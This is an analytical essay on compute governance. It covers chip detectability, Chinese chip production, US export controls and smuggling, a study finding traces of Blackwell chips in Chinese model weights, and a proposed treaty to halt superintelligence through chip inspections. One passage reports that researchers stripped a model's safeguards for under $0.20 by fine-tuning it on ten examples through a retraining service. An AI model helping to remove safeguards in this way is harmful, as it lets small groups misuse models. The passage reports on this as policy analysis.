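Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control compute more easily than the other inputs to AI because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by few suppliers. They rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability, since it is only a file.

Large installations are still easy to detect. Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A satellite can photograph such a building but cannot show what its computers are doing. Small installations are much harder to find. One eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few kettles. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train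 but only a few to run. Inspectors could therefore look for large training runs with some confidence, but they could not expect to find every copy of a finished model.

The owner of a chip can exclude others from using it by refusing to sell it or by disconnecting anyone who rents time on it. But a company that cannot import chips may be able to rent them in another country. In November 2026 the American government was considering stricter rules against Chinese firms doing this, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Pembatasan Cip AS Tak Bendung Kemajuan AI Tiongkok* (2026). Data-centre operators in countries such as Malaysia would then have to find out who was using their chips, as well as where the chips were. Users are much harder to track than chips, because they can rent through another company.

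Chips in a warehouse are easy to count and their speed is easy to measure, but comparing different chips is harder because a chip's rated speed depends on which figure the manufacturer quotes. A processor may do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Public records also do not show where all the chips went. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents about dealings among some 9,700 organisations, but they warn that such documents leave out private deals.

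Concentrated supply is the property of AI chips that held up best in 2026, at least outside China. Barnett thinks tracking new production would be considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. Smuggled chips may leave no formal record, and governments may hide others at military sites or stockpile them before an agreement takes effect.

How much the old chips matter depends on what the holder wants. Suppose the world's installed computing power doubles every year and a government begins tracking all new chips today. If no chips wear out, the share it can account for after t years is

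1 − 1/2^t

which is half after one year and seven-eighths after three. A rival with only old chips soon has a very small share, which is enough for a government that wants to stay ahead. But the old chips still do as much arithmetic as before, and enough of them can complete a large training run however many chips someone else has. A government that wants to prevent every such run would have to find them.

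### China's own chips

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designs the Ascend series, China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips. It expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. About half would be the new Ascend 950.

This figure is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. Huawei had planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, which repeats Bloomberg's reporting. Its leading chip at the time, the 910C, contained two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 of them. Huawei may have raised its plans or switched to chips with fewer dies, or someone may have counted dies as chips. Both figures come from unnamed sources, and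 the earlier one also included dies already in stock. Huawei's output in 2026 could therefore be close to 1.5 million chips or little more than half that.

Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's, according to 聯合新聞網. Even 1.5 million Huawei chips would have at most the computing power of 375,000 of Nvidia's best. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. If Huawei doubled its output in both 2026 and 2027, Nvidia's would have to grow almost tenfold for the forecast to hold, so the forecasters probably expected Huawei to grow more slowly than it now claims. The research firm Bernstein estimates that China had 14 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025. This figure is higher than the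 one for Huawei partly because China has other chipmakers and many imported chips.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the Ascend 950PR without EUV machines, using a process called N+3. It has to print the finest layers with DUV light in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra pass takes time and may spoil the chip. If each pass ruined 1 per cent of the dies, 30 extra passes would leave

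0.99³⁰ = 74 per cent

of them working, even if nothing else went wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes what a dismantled Huawei phone processor revealed about N+3. SMIC was fitting more transistors into the same area than before, but the chip was still well behind foreign ones in efficiency.

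China also makes its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its manufacturers were already producing HBM2, an old generation, and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, ranked first on the TOP500 list in 2026. It has 40,960 Huawei-designed processors, each with about 32 gigabytes of Chinese HBM. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) treats LineShine as proof that a complete Chinese system works on a national scale, though its memory is generations behind HBM4, the newest type.

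LineShine is much weaker evidence that China can make enough memory. An AI chip might need 128 gigabytes, so all the HBM in LineShine would equip

40,960 × 32 / 128 = 10,240 chips

Huawei's target for the Ascend 950PR alone was about 750,000 chips. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, earned seven times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year before. But the company attributed this partly to higher prices for ordinary memory. Those prices also give it a reason to keep making ordinary memory instead of HBM.

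### What limits Chinese production

Production capacity, rather than design, seems to limit the supply of Chinese AI chips. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Buyers had already pushed up the price of the 950PR by about 20 per cent. Liang Wenfeng reportedly told DeepSeek's investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind American ones and that their hardware and software were fine, but that production capacity, especially for advanced processes, would remain the main constraint from 2026 to 2028.

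Most of the evidence supports him, but a rough calculation suggests that wafers alone may not explain the shortage. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase their most advanced production fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that they began with about 20,000. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size AI chips typically use. If only 30 of them work, making 1.6 million dies a year takes

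1,600,000 / (30 × 12) = 4,400 wafers a month

or less than a quarter of the starting capacity. Phone processors and other chips use much of the rest, so the government could get more AI chips by accepting fewer phones. If it did this and output still did not rise, the true limit would be very low yields, packaging or memory.

SMIC has little spare capacity. It used 97.3 per cent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. But this figure covers all its factories, including many that make older kinds of chips and could not produce AI processors.

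A Chinese EUV machine would make most of the extra passes unnecessary, but analysts cited by 聯合新聞網 think China will need at least ten years to match the current technology, and the most pessimistic say 50. Until then, Chinese companies can buy or build more DUV machines, improve their yields, and connect larger numbers of weak chips. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes industry observers who expect much greater breakthroughs within three years. Liang was more cautious and expected the capacity shortage to ease noticeably only after about five years.

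The Chinese industry's own, more ambitious plan would raise advanced production from about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025, on a broader definition of "advanced", to more than 500,000 by 2030. That requires growth of about 75 per cent a year. If American computing power doubled every year over the same period, China would still fall further behind unless it got about 14 per cent more computing power out of each wafer every year.

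## What the export controls on China have done

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, and American export controls are one reason. But smugglers have probably brought in hundreds of thousands of restricted chips, and Chinese companies have rented others abroad. The third premise, that denial reaches its target, is therefore only partly true. The controls' effect depends on how many chips China would have bought without them, which nobody can observe.

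### Four years of changing rules

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Department of Commerce, introduced the first broad controls on China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one aim as keeping China from getting the chips that future AI systems would need.

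At first, the rules restricted a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its best chips, left their arithmetic speed almost unchanged, and kept selling them to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted fast chips regardless of their connection speed. The controls therefore denied China much less computing power in their first year than one might assume.

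Nvidia then designed a much slower chip for China, the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring licences for them in April 2025. Together they could do as much arithmetic as about 220,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing other chips. The United States let H20 sales resume in July 2025, but China restricted the imports.

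The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and limited many countries to roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents each, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

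In December 2025 Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to selected Chinese customers. The H200 is from the same Hopper generation as the H100 and is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government would collect a 25 per cent duty there.

American officials approved more than ten Chinese buyers, but Chinese regulators withheld permission for large imports because they wanted companies to depend less on American technology. The Indian Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If an H200 costs $30,000, that would pay for only 80,000. If the 600,000 figure is right, it must therefore include chips from other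 quarters or chips not yet paid for.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped these shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She did not explain why. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of the sales, had resigned the week before in a scandal connected to a customer that American officials were investigating.

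### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, but it could usually rent time on them in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

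Under a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or their foreign subsidiaries. The rule also covers Macau and other places under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. This gives a chip the same score whether its maker quotes its speed for 16-bit numbers or twice that speed for 8-bit ones. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 16,000, and the limit is

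12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number. Epoch AI counts a Blackwell as about 2.5 H100s, so a Chinese customer would reach the limit with roughly 300 Blackwells.

A customer who used 750 H100s for 100 days, at 40 per cent of their full speed, could perform

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

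The table shows how long the same chips would take to train three models. The first figure comes from the usual formula and DeepSeek's published details, the second from Meta, and the third from an outside estimate.

| Model | Training compute, operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

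The limit therefore allows a Chinese company to rent enough chips for a model like DeepSeek's of 2024, but far too few for the largest models of 2025. It also restricts how many people a company can serve from abroad. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights, 5,800 chips served 100 million users, so 750 would serve about 13 million.

The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low". The Diffusion Rule would have let buyers in many countries import more than twice as much without a licence. The new rule also adds together data centres that share work and applies to data centres that American companies run abroad. It exempts systems that only recommend products, posts or videos. Chinese shopping and social media companies use such systems heavily.

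BIS also now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. It considers the risk of diversion especially high in these countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill that would have given it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, which would mean that companies had been breaking the law for three years without knowing it. Data-centre operators have reason to challenge this interpretation in court.

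Enforcement may also be half-hearted. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Howard Lutnick, the head of the bureau's department, favoured selling chips to China.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, but China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That week Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell Blackwells to China in two or three years, when better chips had replaced them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. On 1 December Holland & Knight still described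 the rule as in force.

Its effects will take time to appear. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

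The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly went to China or disappeared. The total would be 375,000 if investigators had found 80 per cent of it, and 3 million if they had found 10 per cent. Epoch AI considers both rates possible. It lowers the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then combines the result with a second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells.

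Two earlier estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. But the agreement is weak evidence for any of the three estimates, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers.

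Customs records provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In the largest American smuggling case, prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion were diverted, which Epoch AI equates to 141,000 H100s. At the same price, the gap of roughly $3 billion in the customs records would equate to about 170,000. But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, one country may record where goods were made and the other where they were last loaded.

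American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, since 2024, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Between 2023 and November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more. Nvidia's staff later counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the other 50,000 all went to China, they would account for about a sixth of Epoch AI's central estimate. But the count doesn't show where the missing chips are, and Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

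Some buyers need very few chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Controls that greatly reduce China's total supply can easily miss purchases this small.

These estimates leave out rented chips, which remain abroad. The Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* cites a press report of 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They would equal about 90,000 H100s, or 120 times the new limit. Such arrangements were generally legal before November 2026, so they reflect a gap in the rules more than a failure to enforce them.

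### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026 UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six Chinese models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released the models and their weights since April.

Before training begins, a computer fills the model with random numbers. The usual program generates the same numbers from the same starting value, but the chip divides the work among its processing units, so where each number ends up depends on how many units the chip has. Hopper chips have 132 units, while Blackwells have 148 or 152. Training changes almost all the numbers, but a few survive, such as those for words that never appeared in the training text.

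The researchers looked for a starting value and a chip that would reproduce these surviving weights. A Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights they selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while a Hopper chip could not. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the result was reversed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

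This is strong evidence that someone prepared DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a Blackwell, but a company could have created the starting numbers on one chip and trained the model on others. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that the results "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone broke the law. A specially configured AMD chip could produce the same pattern, but the researchers ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and consider it very unlikely for the other five models.

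Few outsiders have checked the study. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked it but does not name them. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, the public code initially covered only five sets of weights, and by mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on real chips.

UnemploymentLabs also estimated that the five largest training runs would have needed about 12,000 Blackwells, including 4,500 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The researchers are not confident in these numbers, which depend on guesses about how long training lasted and how efficiently it ran. If the total is roughly right, it would equal about 30,000 H100s, or less than 5 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers have brought in. In that case, enough chips to train all five models could get through even if customs officers stopped 95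 per cent of the smuggling.

Judging by the same figures, the new rule could make a difference. A run on 4,500 Blackwells would use about 15 times the limit, so a developer renting that many in a single foreign data centre would now need a centre with an American licence. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted servers and using others in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. The rule would not affect servers already in China.

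Several large Chinese developers apparently did not use Blackwell chips. The latest models that the researchers tested from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and two other companies showed only patterns associated with Hopper chips.

### The gap in computing power and in models

According to Epoch AI, about 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The United States has about seven times as much as China, which agrees with Bernstein's estimate that China had 14 per cent of the American total in 2025. Smuggled chips make up about three of China's ten percentage points, and without them the United States would have about ten times as much as China.

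These shares count chips by location rather than by user, so they understate the computing power available to Chinese companies. But China's largest data centres are small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the United States.

The Chinese government is responsible for part of the gap. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so if 600,000 H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong, the government was keeping out almost as much computing power as smugglers had brought in.

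Chinese companies complain that they are short of chips for both training models and serving users. In late 2025 Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the cloud company SuperCloud, said that training leading Chinese models "still relies on Nvidia cards". Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power and left little for research. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the new rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China".

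Some of these executives may have exaggerated, because their companies want the United States to relax its rules. Companies' actions are more convincing. In February 2025 DeepSeek temporarily stopped selling credit to programmers who used its models because it did not have enough servers, and a company with spare chips would be unlikely to turn away paying customers.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the gap in chips suggests. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In October 2025, it found that the best open models (those with published weights) trailed the best models of any kind by an average of only about three months. Most of the leading open models now come from China, but the three-month average also includes earlier American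 ones, such as Meta's Llama series.

Test scores probably understate how far behind the Chinese models are, partly because of distillation and tuning for well-known tests. They also don't measure how many people a developer can serve. Liang Wenfeng reportedly estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek, 12 to 18 months, but he was talking about one company with few chips.

### What would have happened without the controls

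China might have had less computing power than the United States even if it could have bought any chip, because American companies have spent far more on data centres. Measuring the effect of the controls would mean comparing China's position now with what it would have been without them.

In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had been providing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Suppose that, without controls, China would have 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power instead of 10, and that the United States would have 62 per cent instead of 72. The American advantage would be about 3 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold each year, as in the earlier example, China's lag is

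ln(72/10) / ln 12 = 0.79 years with the controls

ln(62/20) / ln 12 = 0.46 years without them

or about nine and a half months instead of five and a half. The controls would then have set China back by four months. If China would have had only 15 per cent of the world's computing power without them, the difference would be just over two months.

The calculation treats each country as a single developer and ignores distillation, so its results are rough. But it shows how a large gap in chips can produce a short time lag.

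Supporters of the controls argue that they take years to have their full effect. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, for instance, calls them critical to preserving the American advantage. A delay is plausible because a laboratory keeps the chips it has when deliveries stop. Suppose two laboratories each start with 100 chips. One doubles its stock every year, while the other can add only 30 chips a year. After one year they have 200 and 130, and after three years 800 and 190. If the controls work this way, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen as the difference in computing power grows. A steady lag of seven months would count against this view, unless distillation or smuggling had increased enough to explain it.

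The controls have clearly made chips scarcer in China, though not unobtainable. Critics who think the controls have failed can point to the smuggled chips and the Blackwell patterns, but these show only that Chinese companies obtained restricted chips, not that they obtained as many as they wanted. Prices are a better test, because restricted chips would cost about the same in China as elsewhere if they were freely available there. Epoch AI reports that resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese company with $1 billion to spend might get only half to two-thirds as many chips as an American one. The controls have been much less effective if the aim was to keep a few dozen chips from a weapons laboratory.

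Others think the controls have backfired by speeding up Chinese chipmaking. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese firms have worked harder on their own AI chips since 2022, and Trump similarly said after meeting Xi that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei was selling AI chips before the first controls. To show that the controls sped up chipmaking, one would need evidence that Chinese companies invested or produced more than they had already planned.

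The controls also both help and hinder Chinese chipmaking. A company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei more money and more experienced customers. But the restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can deliver. Beijing's refusal to admit Nvidia's chips also creates demand for Huawei's, so American policy is not the only cause of Huawei's growth.

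These views are partly compatible. The controls could hold back Chinese developers for several years while encouraging the domestic industry that eventually ends their shortage.

The February 2027 deadline may provide better evidence than the national totals. Some Chinese developers rent many chips abroad, while others rely mainly on chips in China. If the companies that rent abroad then delay their models or limit their services, and the others do not, the rented chips were probably a bottleneck for them. The comparison will work only if BIS refuses most of the licences and the companies cannot quickly find other chips.

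## What holders of compute can obtain with it

American export controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power than they want. The controls give the United States leverage only if they also bring it benefits that outweigh the drawbacks. A holder of compute might want to delay a rival, keep small groups from building dangerous systems, win concessions, or supervise what developers build. One policy can rarely serve all these aims. For example, a government that never intends to sell chips to a rival cannot offer them as a reward for accepting inspections.

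### Delaying a rival

To delay a rival for long, the holder must make the rival's computing power grow more slowly than its own for several years. Before the United States restricted rented chips in November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced compute from foreign data centres by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. If the new rule stopped all this renting and the companies found no replacement, they would have about two-thirds of the compute they would otherwise have had. With the leader's effective compute growing 12-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, they would fall behind by another

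ln(3/2) / ln 12 = 0.16 years

or two months. Distillation and published weights would make the delay even shorter.

The value of a delay depends on how the leader uses it. A company can sign up customers before its rival catches up, and a government could let its developers use their lead for safety research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A longer lead would allow a longer pause, but only if the leading American companies stopped racing each other.

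### Keeping out small groups

To keep terrorists or a small hostile state from using advanced AI, a holder of compute must stop them from training models and from obtaining trained ones. Cost already prevents most of the training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

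But a group can instead download a model's weights and remove the model's safeguards very cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards for less than $0.20 by training it on ten examples. They used OpenAI's retraining service, so a developer that keeps its weights private can have the same problem. Developers therefore have more control over small groups than chip sellers do, because they decide whether to publish weights or let customers retrain models.

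Chip restrictions strict enough to stop such groups would also affect many harmless users. According to research cited by Gomes, the large public cloud services have data centres in only 39 countries, and those data centres contain AI chips in only 30 of them. A university elsewhere already has to rent chips abroad or use models small enough for ordinary computers.

### Bargaining for concessions

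A holder of compute can win concessions only if it can restore the supply as well as stop it, and if the target knows what would end the restrictions. NDTV Profit describes an unspoken bargain behind the trade truce between the United States and China, in which the United States would impose no new technology restrictions and China would keep supplying critical minerals. American officials complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly. The United States then restricted rented chips, and China accused it of breaking the understanding.

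The clearest American gain from approving H200 sales to China was money. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in one quarter. A 25 per cent duty on all of them would have raised $600 million, but the duty covered only some, so the actual amount was probably lower. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from his three meetings with Xi that year. He might have gained even less had he not approved the sales, but nothing suggests that he won a large concession by approving them.

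Divisions within the American government weaken its bargaining position. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, says Chinese officials blame such divisions for the latest restrictions. If they are right, a concession to Trump might not stop another part of his administration from imposing more restrictions.

### Denying chips or selling older ones

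Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, called surrendering the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argued that if Nvidia leaves, Huawei gets its revenue and the programmers who would have written software for its chips. Selling chips that are a generation old keeps those programmers dependent on an American company while American developers use better ones. In January 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, similarly argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

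Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for denying chips to China in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected building AI smarter than almost all people would soon take millions of chips, and that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. He thought even a temporary American lead might become lasting, because AI systems may help build better ones. If so, the two months calculated above could matter far more than they seem to. Both men had a commercial interest, since Nvidia would profit from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

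A seller of chips has less power over its buyers than a seller of gas, because the buyers keep the chips they already have. Suppose a Chinese company owns 100,000 Nvidia chips and buys 50,000 more each year. A year after the United States stops the sales, the company has a third fewer chips than it had planned, but it has spent that year training models on the chips it owns and has had time to adapt its software to other chips.

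The case for selling therefore depends largely on whether the sales slow Chinese chipmaking. In 2026 they probably could not slow it much, because Huawei could sell every chip it could make and would lose revenue to Nvidia only once it had chips to spare. The argument about programmers is stronger, since a company that has used Nvidia's software for years may be slow to switch even when Chinese chips become plentiful.

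The H200 episode hardly tested either side's argument, because China let in relatively few of the chips. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. A seller cannot make buyers dependent on its chips if their government sees that risk and accepts a shortage to avoid it.

Some leading Chinese laboratories had access abroad to Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200, so China gave up less by refusing it. The refusal therefore does not show that Chinese companies had no use for the H200 or that Chinese chips were good enough. If the United States enforces the rule on rented chips and offers the H200 again, China's response will be better evidence of how much it is willing to give up for independence.

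### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Private companies also decide who gets compute. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and in November it agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. Google agreed that October to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its own AI chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. All three suppliers compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Marciniak reports that European competition authorities think companies could use access to compute to shut rivals out of the market.

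OpenAI may have come closest to this position. According to press reports, its employees complained in 2024 that Microsoft was not giving them enough computing power. But Microsoft was short of capacity itself, so the complaints do not show that it was trying to hold OpenAI back. In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI signed with Amazon a few days later.

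No public evidence shows that a cloud company has deliberately deprived a rival laboratory of chips. This is weak evidence that it never happens, since the contracts are mostly secret. Suppliers also have reasons not to do it. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and profit when it grows, and a laboratory that loses one supplier can go to another, as OpenAI did. Suppliers are more likely to use their position to get better terms, such as a stake in the laboratory or a promise to use the supplier's chips.

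Nvidia has more power over its customers because fewer companies can replace it. In July 2026 it stopped supplying about half its Asian buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. It also told data-centre operators that more than half of their business had to come from companies outside China.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule on rented chips could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. According to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*, Nvidia's Colette Kress said total revenue would not suffer because so many other customers were waiting. She had reason to reassure investors, but her answer is plausible as long as demand exceeds supply.

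### Supervising what developers build

Scher and colleagues want to use control of chips to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. They believe it could cause human extinction and propose halting work towards it, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, has five main steps:

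1. Within 120 days, each country finds every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and places it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.
2. Inspectors monitor the factories that make high-bandwidth memory and processor dies. They follow these parts through packaging, testing and assembly until the finished chips reach a declared facility. A factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.
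3. Inspectors check what the chips are doing. They can install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared calculations. They can also require slow connections between chips, which allow inference but make large training runs impractical.
4. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal. Those between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, while smaller runs need none.
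5. Governments restrict research that would let developers build more capable models with less compute.

Existing models could continue to run, but developers could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

The limits in the first and fourth steps complement each other. At half their rated speed for 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week but would take two years to perform 10²⁴. A group with undeclared chips could therefore train only small models in a reasonable time.

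The research restrictions are the most controversial step, but the others would soon fail without them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, inspectors must find ever smaller groups of chips to prevent the same models. After three years, the limit would have to be

16 / 3³ = 0.6 H100

or less than one chip. Scher and colleagues already expect a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce. They think intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

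The members would sell AI chips only to each other to encourage other countries to join. Countries without their own chip industry would then have a strong reason to accept inspections. China would have a weaker one, because it can make some of its own chips and would have to let foreigners into its factories. Its gain from joining would shrink as it made more chips.

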